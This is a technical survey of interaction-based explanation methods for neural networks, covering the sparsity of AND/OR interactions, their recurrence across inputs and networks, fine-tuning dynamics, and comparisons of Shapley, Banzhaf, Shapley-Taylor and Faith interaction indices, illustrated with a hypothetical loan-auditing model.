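| Odd number present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |
| Number present | 10 | 10 | 11 |

So a short list of AND and OR interactions shows that this vocabulary suits the model's outputs, but not that the model computes with ANDs and ORs. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) built *HarsanyiNet*, which, unlike an ordinary network, is designed to compute this way. Each of its internal units is active only when every variable in a particular set is present, and the output is a weighted sum of these units.

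The number of interactions can also depend on how an auditor masks variables. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyzes the parity of three binary inputs, where masking an input means averaging over its two possible values. The average is ½ if any input is masked, so the only interaction has order three. If the inputs are all 1 and masking sets them to 0 instead, the same function has seven interactions.

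### Functions that need long lists

Ren and colleagues list five cases in which interactions may not be sparse. The first is random noise in the output. The second is a score whose sign depends on whether the number of variables present is odd or even. The third is an OR over many variables, such as recognizing the sky from any one of many blue patches. The fourth is a periodic function, such as the sine of a sum. The fifth is a task that depends on every variable, such as judging the parity of a string of digits.

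For the sky, they suggest treating the large OR as a single concept and removing it before computing the rest, which is essentially what OR interactions do. They set parity aside as untypical of classification because it involves "no inference patterns". They also trained a small network on parity, using 1,000 strings of ten digits, until it classified all of them correctly. The values of *p* were between about 9.9 and 19.7, far above those of the language models, which confirms that the third assumption fits parity poorly. It is odd, though, to say that parity has no pattern, because its rule can be stated in one sentence.

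Simple counting rules can cause the same problem in an audit. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (refuse) when a file contains at least five of ten warning signs, and 0 otherwise. Describing this rule takes 638 AND interactions or 386 OR interactions, though a mixture might need fewer. In the AND list, each set of five signs has a strength of 1, while the set of all ten has a strength of 126. Dropping interactions weaker than 5% of the strongest would therefore remove every set of five, and these are the combinations that define the rule.

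The auditor could get a shorter list by choosing a different output score. If each warning sign raises the log-odds of refusal by the same amount, the model has only ten interactions on that scale, even if its final decisions follow the five-sign rule. A long list may therefore mean that the model is complicated, or only that the auditor has chosen an unsuitable score or vocabulary.

### Newer models, untrained networks and other groups

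Newer models also show low counts. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4, along with image and 3D-shape networks. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 per model, usually out of 2,048, and did not depend much on model size. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the largest systems. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* also reports sparse interactions in language models, using 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset.

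Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a short list of interactions predicts the model's output, which matters more to an auditor than how many interactions pass a threshold. They kept the 100 strongest interactions, added a constant to reduce the error, and compared the result with the model's output on every masked input. The list explained about 99.7% of the variation in the scores. By contrast, the best 100 of 1,024 Fourier terms would explain only about 43% of the variation in a table of random numbers. The comparison is rough because the AND–OR vocabulary has twice as many terms to choose from, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The 99.7% result is the best evidence that a few interactions can summarize these models, at least for ten chosen words or patches.

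Counting salient interactions in the same network before and after training, with the same corrections and threshold, would separate the effect of learning from that of the extraction method. Ren and colleagues found medium-order interactions in untrained networks, and random scores would produce a similar pattern. There are more possible sets of medium size, and noise grows with order, so the total strength would peak at around order six of ten. Early training strengthens low-order interactions, but the published curves are normalized at each stage, so they don't show how much shorter the list of salient interactions becomes.

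Nearly all of these measurements come from Zhang's group. The only outside measurement of sparsity in AND interactions appears to be by Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) at Berkeley and Santa Barbara. *Learning to Understand* computed every AND interaction for a breast-cancer classifier built from decision trees and for two BERT language models, one judging sentiment and the other answering multiple-choice questions. Each input had about 20 variables, and ten inputs were tested per task. A few thousand of the roughly one million possible interactions were enough to match the model's output almost perfectly, and low-order interactions accounted for most of that match.

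This supports the claim that interactions are sparse relative to the number possible, but the lists are much longer than those for ten variables. If the number of salient interactions grew with the square of the number of variables, doubling the variables would turn a list of 50 into one of 200. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used only AND interactions and counted how many they needed for a close match, not how many passed a threshold. Even so, a few thousand interactions per decision would be much easier for a search algorithm to process than for a person to read.

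## Does a short list of interactions show that a network reasons with symbols?

A list of 100 interactions that predicts almost every masked output is a good summary of a model's behaviour on one input. Zhang's group often treats such a list as more than a summary, and its papers tend not to separate three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
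| Summary | A few interactions predict the output on masked versions of one input | A comparison with the model's real outputs |
| Recurrence | The same interactions appear on other inputs and in other networks | More overlap than chance would produce |
| Mechanism | The network computes its answer with these interactions | Interventions inside the network |

The word "symbolic" makes it easy to confuse the summary claim with the mechanism claim. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*, present the sparsity theorem as a proof that symbolic concepts emerge, but add that they more precisely mean "sparse primitive inference patterns". Sparsity is part of the summary claim. The mechanism claim is that the network itself infers using these patterns, which a theorem about how many interactions are large cannot establish.

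### Recurrence across inputs

Li and Zhang tested whether interactions are only a mathematical transformation of the network's output. They reasoned that an artefact of the formula would probably give a different list for every input, while a pattern the network had learned should recur across inputs. They trained small networks on tic-tac-toe boards, wifi signal strengths, handwritten digits, faces, birds and 3D shapes, and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input at the usual 5% threshold.

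An interaction can only recur across inputs if their variables correspond. Li and Zhang matched the variables by hand, dividing each motorbike into nine parts, such as the light, the seat and the front wheel, and doing much the same with faces and birds. In five motorbikes they show, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame always raised the score, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it.

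They then built a dictionary for each category from the sets that were salient in the most inputs, and measured what share of an average input's salient interactions the dictionary contained. When they raised the threshold to 10%, dictionaries of 30 to 100 sets usually covered 60% to 80% of those interactions. At 5%, the same coverage required 40 to 150 sets.

These figures need a comparison with chance, which Li and Zhang do not give for the dictionaries. Nine parts allow 512 possible sets. If each of the 100 motorbikes had 30 salient sets drawn at random, the 100 most frequent sets would cover about 30%, so 60% is clearly better than chance. The evidence from the birds is weaker, because they have only eight parts, which allow 256 sets, and only 20 annotated images. The 100 most frequent random sets would cover about 63% for the birds, because sets chosen for their frequency in 20 images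 will fit those images. Building the dictionary on some inputs and measuring its coverage on others would remove this problem.

Recurring interactions also mostly kept the same sign. For each one, Li and Zhang took the inputs in a category where it was salient and calculated the share in which it had its more common sign. The average share, weighted by frequency, was usually above 0.8. If signs were random, the expected share would be a little over 0.5 for an interaction salient in many inputs, 0.75 for one salient in two or three, and 1 for one salient only once. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the frequent interactions.

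Li and Zhang's best argument against the artefact theory comes from corrupting the training data. They gave some of the wifi examples random labels and, in a separate test, mixed random noise into the inputs. In both tests, the dictionaries covered less and the signs became less consistent as the corruption increased. Universal matching still holds for the corrupted networks, so the formula alone cannot explain why interactions recur. The recurrence must also depend on what the network has learned.

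An auditor would find recurrence harder to test in a language model than in a model that reads loan files. Li and Zhang's text examples are individual sentences. In "It's just not very smart", a sentiment classifier had an interaction of −2.56 between "not" and "very" and one of 0.95 between "just" and "very", but the next sentence may contain none of these words. Every loan file has a postcode and a surname, so the auditor can treat each field as the same variable throughout.

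### Recurrence across networks

Separately trained networks share interactions too. Li and Zhang took the salient interactions of one network on a given input and measured what share were also salient in another network trained for the same task. The share ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95, against less than 0.05 for random sets. Stronger interactions recurred more often. Between two VGG-13 image networks trained to recognize a handwritten 3, 61% of the first network's interactions above the 5% threshold were also salient in the second, as were 77% of those above 10% and 95% of those above 30%. The second network's threshold stayed at 5%, so a strong interaction in the first could match a weak one in the second.

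At the usual threshold, roughly four in ten entries on one network's list were missing from the other's. Random sets are also too easy a comparison. Salient interactions in trained networks tend to involve few parts, and nine parts allow only 9 single parts and 36 pairs. If two networks each had 25 salient interactions, all single parts or pairs, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 56%. A stricter control would draw random sets of the same sizes as the networks' interactions. The 95% figure would probably still exceed that baseline, but the lower figures might not.

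The overlap could also exist only because the two VGG-13 networks behave alike. Both classified the digits perfectly, and networks with similar scores on masked inputs will have similar interactions, at least at low orders.

Chen and colleagues, who designed the extraction method that favours shared interactions, treat an interaction's presence in more than one network as a sign of faithfulness. They compared two BERT models, two larger language models (LLaMA and OPT-1.3B) and two image networks, and found that each pair was more likely to share low-order interactions than high-order ones. They suggest that interactions found in only one network may be overfitted or meaningless. Shared interactions may be a reasonable guide to what a task requires, but an auditor is examining one model, and a fault peculiar to that model would be among the interactions that other networks lack.

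### How interactions change during training

If interactions reflect learning, they should change in an orderly way as a network learns. In their paper on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues followed image networks (AlexNet and VGG), BERT language models and a 3D-shape network through training. They counted an interaction as salient if its strength was at least 3% of the average difference between the scores for full and fully masked inputs, and added up the strengths at each order.

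The networks' interactions changed in two phases during training. In the first, the medium- and high-order interactions present before training shrank almost to nothing while low-order ones grew. In the second, the networks gradually acquired interactions of increasingly high order. The second phase began at about the point where the gap between test and training loss started to widen, a common sign of overfitting.

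Their explanation treats training as a regression that becomes less noisy over time:

1. The target is the set of interactions in the finished network.
2. At each stage, the network fits that target as well as it can, but noise disturbs the signal for each interaction. The variance of the noise doubles with every variable in the set.
3. When the noise is large, the best fit gives little weight to high-order interactions, much as a statistician would give little weight to an unreliable measurement.
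4. As the noise declines, high-order interactions gain weight relative to low-order ones. Ren and colleagues state this as a proposition and check it numerically for different numbers of variables.

The resulting curves match the measured ones well, partly because Ren and colleagues take the final interactions from the trained network and choose the noise level that fits best at each stage. The theory therefore describes when interactions of different orders appear, but it does not predict which interactions the network will end up with or that there will be few of them.

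Cheng and colleagues measure how well interactions of each order generalize to new data. They average each interaction's strength over the training inputs and over the test inputs, and note which average is smaller. They then divide the sum of the smaller averages by the sum of the larger ones. If two interactions average 2 and 1 in training and both average 1 in testing, the result is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 2/3. Low-order interactions get higher values than high-order ones.

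They also propose that generalizable interactions weaken as order rises, while non-generalizable ones form a spindle, with most of their strength at medium orders. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters of trained image networks and, in a separate experiment, made small adversarial changes to the inputs. In both experiments, the new interactions formed a spindle. This is weak evidence about overfitting, because random changes to the scores would produce a spindle regardless of what the network had learned.

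High-order interactions are also fragile. When Li and Zhang attacked a digit classifier with adversarial changes to its images, order-one interactions changed by 0.81 times their original strength and order-six interactions by 14.89 times. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because small changes to the scores accumulate as the order increases.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether any particular interaction will generalize, so an interaction's order is at best a rough guide to whether it will. An auditor would also need to know more than whether an interaction generalizes. For example, a lender's model that penalizes one postcode would have a low-order interaction that carries over well to new files.

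### What fine-tuning does to a language model's interactions

In May 2026, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* applied the same approach to supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on example answers. The study fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on legal questions, general instructions, and Reddit comments labelled by emotion. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At successive stages, the study sorted salient interactions into those that fine-tuning had removed, those it had preserved, and new ones.

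Two measures were used to judge the quality of the interactions. The first is the share of total strength that comes from interactions that also appear, with the same sign, in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. The second is the uncancelled share, the absolute value of the sum of all effects divided by their total strength. For example, effects of 3 and 1 have an uncancelled share of 1, while effects of 3, −2 and −1 have a share of 0.

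Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order and scored close to zero on both measures. Usually more than half of the preserved interactions, weighted by strength, also appeared in the second model. Later in training, the models acquired many new high-order interactions that largely cancelled one another, as the gap between training and test loss widened. The study concludes that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, and that this useful stage is extremely brief.

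Training for 1,000 steps is brief only in relative terms, however, because each step used 64 examples, for a total of 64,000. That is slightly more than one pass through the roughly 58,000 Reddit comments and more than four passes through the 15,000 general instructions. Training then continued to 30 passes, long enough that overfitting is unsurprising.

A more serious problem is that the study treats cancellation as a sign of noise. The lender's model, which refuses any file with at least five of ten warning signs, has 638 AND interactions. Their total strength is 5,503, but their effects add up to only 1 once positive and negative values cancel, so the uncancelled share is about 0.02%. By this measure, a precise rule would count as almost pure noise. Allowing OR interactions might improve the figure, but the example shows that high-order interactions that cancel can be part of a real rule.

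The study also gives three reasons for thinking that the preserved interactions are the main basis of the model's predictions. Compared with the removed interactions, their effects cancel less, each one contributes more on average, and they predict test answers better on their own. But all three results depend on the same sum of effects. If the effects in a group cancel, their sum and average are both near zero, and the group gives the right answer log-odds near 0, which is a probability of about 50%. The second and third results therefore add little to the first.

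Some of the apparent removals may come from the extraction method. Chen and colleagues' two lists for a single BERT model overlapped by only 21%, so an interaction can disappear from a list even when the network has not changed. Extracting two lists from the same stage of fine-tuning would show how often this happens, but the study does not describe such a control. Still, extraction noise would not explain why the removals are concentrated in the first 1,000 steps, so the overall trend is probably real, even if the sorting of individual interactions is unreliable.

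### Equal outputs give equal interactions

All the evidence so far concerns outputs. The formula for an AND interaction uses only the scores on masked inputs, so two models with the same scores on every masked version of an input have the same AND interactions, even if they compute those scores differently. They also get the same list of AND and OR interactions if the extraction procedure starts from the same values. Adding up the interactions gives back the scores, so a complete list of interactions contains the same information as a complete table of scores.

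Three programs could produce the eight scores of the loan model:

- An adding program adds 1 for the missed payment and 3 for the postcode and surname together, then subtracts 1 if all three phrases are present.
- A checking program looks for the postcode and surname. If it finds both, it returns 3 and stops. Otherwise, it returns 1 if there is a missed payment and 0 if there isn't.
- A lookup program finds the file's combination of phrases in a table with eight rows.

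All three have AND interactions of 1, 3 and −1, but only the adding program has a step that corresponds to the −1. The checking program does not read the missed payment once it has found the postcode and surname. If the lender told a refused applicant whose file contains all three phrases that the model used the missed payment, that would be true if the model were the adding program but false if it were the checking program. An auditor who masked every combination of these three phrases still could not tell which program the lender uses.

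Recurrence doesn't help distinguish the three programs, because they would have the same interactions, with the same signs, on every file that contains these phrases. An auditor who compared the adding program with the checking program would find 100% overlap, even though the two compute their answers differently.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with BERT supports the same point. Both extractions used the same network and sentence, so the computation was the same, yet most of the strongest interactions differed. At most one of the two lists can describe how BERT processed the sentence, and we can't tell from the outputs which one does, if either.

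### Is an exact match enough?

In reply, Ren and colleagues in Zhang's group accept that a network has no explicit neuron for an AND relationship, but argue that the function as a whole "must equivalently encode" one. They give four reasons for regarding interactions as faithful: they are few, they match the network's output on every masked input, they recur across inputs, and each consistently pushes the output towards one category. Cheng and colleagues, from the same group, make a similar argument more cautiously, writing that the match with the network's outputs allows people to "roughly consider" interactions as the patterns that the network uses.

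The reply is partly convincing. Ren and colleagues present their work as a response to long-standing criticism of explanations fitted to a network after training. They cite Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations of this kind could do harm in high-stakes decisions, and Ghassemi and colleagues, who called relying on them in medicine a false hope. A short list that correctly predicts the network's outputs on all 1,024 masked inputs answers the complaint about inaccuracy, at least for those inputs. An auditor who only wants to know what the network would output without certain phrases can get the right answer from such a list, however the network works.

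However, the reply fails as an argument about mechanism. The loan model's AND-only and mixed lists both match all eight scores, but only the AND-only list gives the missed payment an effect of its own. If an exact match were enough to make a list the model's pattern of inference, both lists would qualify, even though they contradict each other about the missed payment.

The group is more cautious in some of its papers. Chen and colleagues write that universal matching is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. Li and Zhang conclude that it is still hard to call interactions "an essential explanation of the DNN" (deep neural network).

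Evidence for the mechanism claim has to come from inside the model. In the adding program, deleting the step that subtracts 1 would raise the score for the full file from 3 to 4 and leave the other seven scores the same. The checking program has no step whose deletion would do this.

The equivalent test in a neural network would be to find internal activity that appears only when every variable in a set is present, switch it off, and check that only that set's interaction disappears. HarsanyiNet should pass, because its designers built it from units that work this way. For ordinary networks, Li and Zhang, Ren and colleagues, and the fine-tuning study measured only outputs, so the claim about mechanism remains untested.

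## How do the competing interaction indices differ?

An interaction index is a rule that assigns numbers to sets of variables, usually up to a chosen size. A full list of AND interactions for ten variables has 1,024 entries, and few auditors would want to read past the pairs. When the list stops at pairs, some indices drop the effects of larger sets, while others add shares of them to the pairs and single variables. The indices differ mostly in how large those shares are.

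### Averaging over contexts

The common starting point is the effect of a set *S* when some other variables, *T*, are present throughout:

*D*(*S*, *T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) × *v*(*T* ∪ *L*), added up over every subset *L* of *S*.

In the loan model, the postcode and surname have a joint effect of 3 when the missed payment is masked and 2 when it is present. An index has to combine these two values into one number. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a large family of indices as weighted sums of *D*(*S*, *T*), with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets.

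The AND interaction is *D*(*S*, ∅), so for this pair it is the 3.

The Shapley interaction index, for which Roubens and Grabisch gave axioms, averages over all contexts. With *n* variables in total, *s* of them in *S* and *t* in *T*, it is

The interaction index for *S* is the sum of *t*! (*n* − *s* − *t*)! / (*n* − *s* + 1)! × *D*(*S*, *T*) over every *T* that shares no variable with *S*.

We can get the same weights by treating the members of *S* as one player, shuffling the players, and averaging *D* over the random orders, each time with the players that come before the merged player switched on. The missed payment comes before the pair in half the orders, so the pair gets 2.5. For a single variable, the formula gives the Shapley value.

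The Banzhaf interaction index instead includes each outside variable independently with probability 1/2, so every context has the same weight, 1/2^(*n* − *s*). With only one outside variable, the result is again 2.5, but the two indices can differ when there are more.

Neither index adjusts for the largest interaction size that the explanation includes. The Shapley values of single variables already add up to the full score, so adding the values for pairs counts some effects twice.

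### Indices built for a chosen order

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, designed an index whose numbers add up to the full score. Let *k* be the highest order in the list. Sets smaller than *k* keep their AND interactions. A set of exactly *k* variables gets

(*k*/*n*) × Σ *D*(*S*, *T*) / C(*n* − 1, *t*), added up over every *T* outside *S*.

This also corresponds to a random order, but the context is now the variables that come before every member of *S*. The missed payment comes before both the postcode and the surname in a third of all orders, so the postcode and surname pair gets (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 2, or 8/3.

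*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) starts from the Shapley interaction index and corrects the double counting. Its *n*-Shapley values cover sets of up to *n* variables, with *n* written as *k* here. Sets of size *k* get their Shapley interaction index. Each smaller set *S*, of size *s*, gets its value from the list of order *k* − 1, plus the Bernoulli number *B*₍ₖ₋ₛ₎ times the sum of the Shapley interaction indices of all sets of size *k* that contain *S*. These constants make the whole list add up correctly. The first is −1/2, so in a list that goes up to pairs, each single variable gets its Shapley value minus half the sum of the interaction indices of its pairs.

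Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name, treats the problem as curve fitting. It chooses numbers *E*(*S*) for all sets of up to *k* variables to minimize

Σ μ(*T*) × (*v*(*T*) − Σ *E*(*S*))².

The outer sum covers every masked version, and the inner one every listed set whose members are all present. The weights are μ(*T*) = (*n* − 1) / (C(*n*, *t*) × *t* × (*n* − *t*)), and the fit must be exact for the full input and the fully masked one. The solution for a non-empty set is its AND interaction *I*(*S*) plus a correction:

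*E*(*S*) = *I*(*S*) + (−1)^(*k* − *s*) × *s*/(*k* + *s*) × C(*k*, *s*) × Σ C(*t* − 1, *k*) / C(*t* + *k* − 1, *k* + *s*) × *I*(*T*),

where the sum covers every set *T* that contains *S* and has more than *k* variables.

Faith-Banzhaf is the version with equal weights and no exact fit required. Its correction is

(−1)^(*k* − *s*) × Σ (1/2)^(*t* − *s*) × C(*t* − *s* − 1, *k* − *s*) × *I*(*T*),

over the same sets. At order *k*, its numbers are the ordinary Banzhaf interaction indices. Game theorists knew this connection well before machine learning took it up. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) credits earlier work for it and extends it to unequal weights.

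Both corrections involve only sets larger than *k*. If the model has no interactions above order *k*, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf return the AND interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that the same is true of Shapley-Taylor and *n*-Shapley values. These indices therefore differ only in how they account for interactions above order *k*, which are too large to be listed.

### A three-way AND explained with pairs

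Suppose a lender's model adds 1 to the refusal score only when a file contains all three of these phrases: a missed payment, a particular postcode and a particular surname. The only nonzero AND interaction is for the triple, with a value of 1, but the auditor asks for a list that includes only single phrases and pairs.

Each index averages a pair's effect, which is 1 when the third phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index orders the pair as a single unit, and the third phrase comes before it in half of all orders, so the value is 1/2. Shapley-Taylor orders all three phrases separately, and the third phrase comes before both members of the pair in a third of orders, so the value is 1/3. The Banzhaf index includes the third phrase with probability 1/2, so its value is also 1/2.

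For Faith-Shap, let *x* be the number for each single phrase and *y* the number for each pair. The exact fit to the full file requires 3*x* + 3*y* = 1, so *y* = 1/3 − *x*. The list predicts *x* for a file with one phrase and 2*x* + *y* = *x* + 1/3 for a file with two, but both true scores are 0. With three variables, all these files have equal weight, so the best fit minimizes *x*² + (*x* + 1/3)², which gives *x* = −1/6 and *y* = 1/2. The closed formula and an alternative formula in *InstaSHAP* (2025) give the same numbers.

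The last three columns below show the score an auditor would predict by adding the listed numbers for the phrases present, plus any constant.

| Index | Each single | Each pair | One phrase | Two phrases | Three phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND, all orders (triple = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND, cut off at pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
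| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 9/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| *n*-Shapley, order two | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 1/8) | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Every list that stops at pairs can mislead an auditor. The AND list would lead them to conclude that none of the phrases matters. The Shapley interaction index makes a missed payment appear to count against an applicant on its own, and its values add up to 5/2 for a file that scores 1. Shapley-Taylor makes a postcode and surname appear to raise the score by 1/3 without a missed payment. With Faith-Shap, an auditor could take the −1/6 to mean that missing a payment helps the applicant, when it only offsets pair effects that are too large.

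Dhamdhere and colleagues argued against the Shapley interaction index because it can lead to such negative numbers. Their example is a model with three features that each add 1, plus *c* when all three are present. They subtracted half the interaction value of each pair from the single effects of both its features, as order-two *n*-Shapley values do. They report a single effect of 1 − *c*/3, which would be negative when *c* exceeds 3. Their own definition gives 1 − *c*/6, which is negative only when *c* exceeds 6, but their objection still holds. Faith-Shap has the same problem with this model.

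*n*-Shapley values and Faith-Shap always agree when there are three variables and the explanation stops at pairs, but they can differ when there are more variables. Suppose a model outputs 1 when all ten of its variables are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair gets 1/9 under both the Shapley interaction index and *n*-Shapley values, about 0.055 under Faith-Shap, 1/45 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/256 under Banzhaf. Each single variable gets −0.4 under *n*-Shapley values and about −0.15 under Faith-Shap. An auditor who applies the same threshold to every index could therefore find all the pairs in one list and none in another.

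The original loan model is a less extreme case because most of its behaviour fits into pairs. All the indices give the pair of postcode and surname the largest value, between 2.5 and 3. The postcode on its own gets 7/6 under the Shapley interaction index, 1/6 under Faith-Shap and 0 under Shapley-Taylor. An auditor would find the discriminatory pair with any of these indices, but a claim that the postcode matters by itself would depend on which one they used.

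### What the axioms settle

Supporters of each index usually defend it with axioms. All the indices above satisfy three of the Shapley value's four axioms, extended from single variables to sets: linearity (for weighted sums of scores), symmetry (for interchangeable variables) and dummy (for variables that never change the score).

The fourth axiom, efficiency, is more divisive. It requires the numbers for all listed sets to add up to the difference between the full and fully masked scores. Once the list includes pairs, more than one index can satisfy all four axioms. In the three-way AND, for example, symmetry gives each single the same number, *x*, and each pair the same number, *y*, and efficiency requires 3*x* + 3*y* = 1. Any value of *x* can meet this requirement, so each index needs a further condition to pick one.

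Dhamdhere and colleagues add an axiom called interaction distribution. If a score is a pure AND of some set of variables, the set's smaller subsets get nothing unless they are of the highest listed order. That makes *x* zero and *y* 1/3. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices instead satisfy a recursive axiom, which defines a pair's interaction as one variable's value with the other present minus its value with the other absent. Faith-Shap requires the numbers to minimize a weighted squared error over the masked versions.

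| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | Interaction distribution | Best fit | What singles it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, all orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no error | Exact match on every masked version |
| Shapley interaction | Yes | No | No | No | The three axioms, the recursive axiom, and Shapley values for singles |
| Banzhaf interaction | Yes | No | No | No | The three axioms, the recursive axiom, and Banzhaf values for singles |
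| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The three axioms, efficiency and interaction distribution |
| *n*-Shapley | Yes | Yes | No | No | Its recursive construction, with constants that ensure efficiency |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The three axioms, efficiency and best fit |
| Faith-Banzhaf | Yes | No | No | Yes | The three axioms, 2-efficiency and best fit |

The entries for indices other than the AND interaction apply to lists that stop short of the full order. The 2-efficiency in the last row means that if an auditor merges two words into one phrase, the phrase's value should equal the sum of the two words' values. The Banzhaf value passes this test in the three-way AND, where each variable has a value of 1/4 and merging two of them gives a variable with a value of 1/2. The Shapley value fails because each variable has a value of 1/3, but merging two gives 1/2 instead of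 2/3. 2-efficiency may matter to auditors because they often merge words to save computation.

Tsai and colleagues call their own axioms more natural than the recursive and interaction distribution axioms, which seems hard to prove. Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted to keep high-order effects out of low-order numbers, and that is also reasonable. Both papers support their choices with examples, but the examples rest on different ideas of which inputs matter.

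### When indices disagree about the sign

In one example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task. A person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 per person, minus 0.2 for every pair in the group, so all eleven together produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair, because nobody produces anything alone and nothing is left to divide among the pairs. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191.

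For a group of five people, the true output is 3. Faith-Shap predicts 2.84 and Shapley-Taylor predicts 0. For one person alone, Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0, while Faith-Shap predicts 0.95. Tsai and colleagues consider a value close to 1 more sensible because it reflects what people add to larger groups. But an auditor who wants to know whether one phrase is enough to cause a refusal would need an index that is correct for a single input, as Shapley-Taylor is here.

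In another example, a family earns 3 from its first wind turbine, which costs nothing to build. Further turbines cost money, but less with each one added. Shapley-Taylor gives a pair of family members −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12, while Faith-Shap gives 0.07. Tsai and colleagues expect a positive number because building together saves money. But two members earn about 1.8 together, against 3 for either alone, so the AND interaction of the pair is about −4.2. The interaction between two members is negative when they are the only ones and becomes positive once more have joined, so the sign of an index depends on how much weight it gives to small groups.

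Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Shapley interaction index for its treatment of majority rules. If a score is 1 when at least two of three warning signs are present and 0 otherwise, every pair has an index of 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single sign 0, which looks more like the rule. By the formulas above, Faith-Shap gives each pair 0 and each sign 1/3, so an auditor would see no interactions. But Faith-Shap predicts 1/3 for one sign and 2/3 for two, so a cutoff of 1/2 would classify every case correctly. Shapley-Taylor predicts the rule less well, because it gives only 1/3 for two signs and the same cutoff would misclassify those cases.

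### Comparisons on real models

Few studies directly compare the indices on neural networks. The benchmark by Thies and colleagues covers 54 datasets, but it tests how accurately different programs estimate a given index, so it does not help an auditor choose between indices.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) compares pairwise indices on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. It uses a weighted form of Faith-Banzhaf in which each word or image patch is kept with probability *p*. All masked versions count equally at *p* = 0.5, and a higher *p* gives more weight to those close to the original input.

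Each input in the pointing game is an image made of four pictures, with a caption that names between one and four of the objects. A good explanation should show positive interactions between a word and the patches with its object, and negative interactions between that word and the other patches. The score is the share of total interaction strength with the correct sign. The averages below cover 500 inputs, and random numbers would score 0.25.

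| Explanation | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, *p* = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, *p* = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, *p* = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

With four objects, moving from Shapley values to Shapley interactions raises the score by 0.49, while changing the weights of the pairwise index changes it by at most 0.05. For this task, including pairs mattered far more than the choice of index. First-order attributions were bound to do poorly, though, because one number per patch cannot show which word the patch relates to.

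XCLIP, an earlier method, estimates only interactions between words and patches. It leaves out the effects of single words and patches, and interactions within the image or within the text. The pointing game does not penalize this omission, and XCLIP scored best there with several objects. It did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues removed parts of the input and checked whether each explanation ranked the remaining combinations correctly. They suspect that the omission caused the poor result.

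In the removal test, explanations with *p* = 0.7 were more faithful when up to half of the input was missing, and those with *p* = 0.3 were more faithful when more than half was missing. Shapley interactions did well on average. The methods had similar running times, although the Banzhaf versions used about 2.1 million scores per input and the Shapley version used about 131,000. The Banzhaf versions used more because independent masking lets the program combine every masked image with every masked caption.

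For language models, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor as baselines for its own search method. On film reviews scored by DistilBERT, a small sentiment model, high-order Faith-Banzhaf came close to that method in faithfulness, but its running time rose steeply with review length. The paper measured faithfulness on 10,000 random masks per review, all weighted equally. Faith-Banzhaf minimizes error under this same equal weighting, so the test favours it over Faith-Shap.

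Fitting Fourier terms directly also usually gave more faithful results than fitting the AND terms of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. Up to a given order, both sets of terms can express the same functions, so the difference must come from how the fitting handles noise, limited samples and the penalty on large terms. An auditor comparing two indices may therefore be comparing their fitting procedures.

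Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT sentiment model on 50 film reviews of 15 words each, and counted how many model runs each pairwise index needed for an average squared error below 0.001. Faith-Shap needed about 890, Shapley-Taylor about 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index about 3,960. The researchers estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling random orders, so part of the gap may come from the estimation methods.

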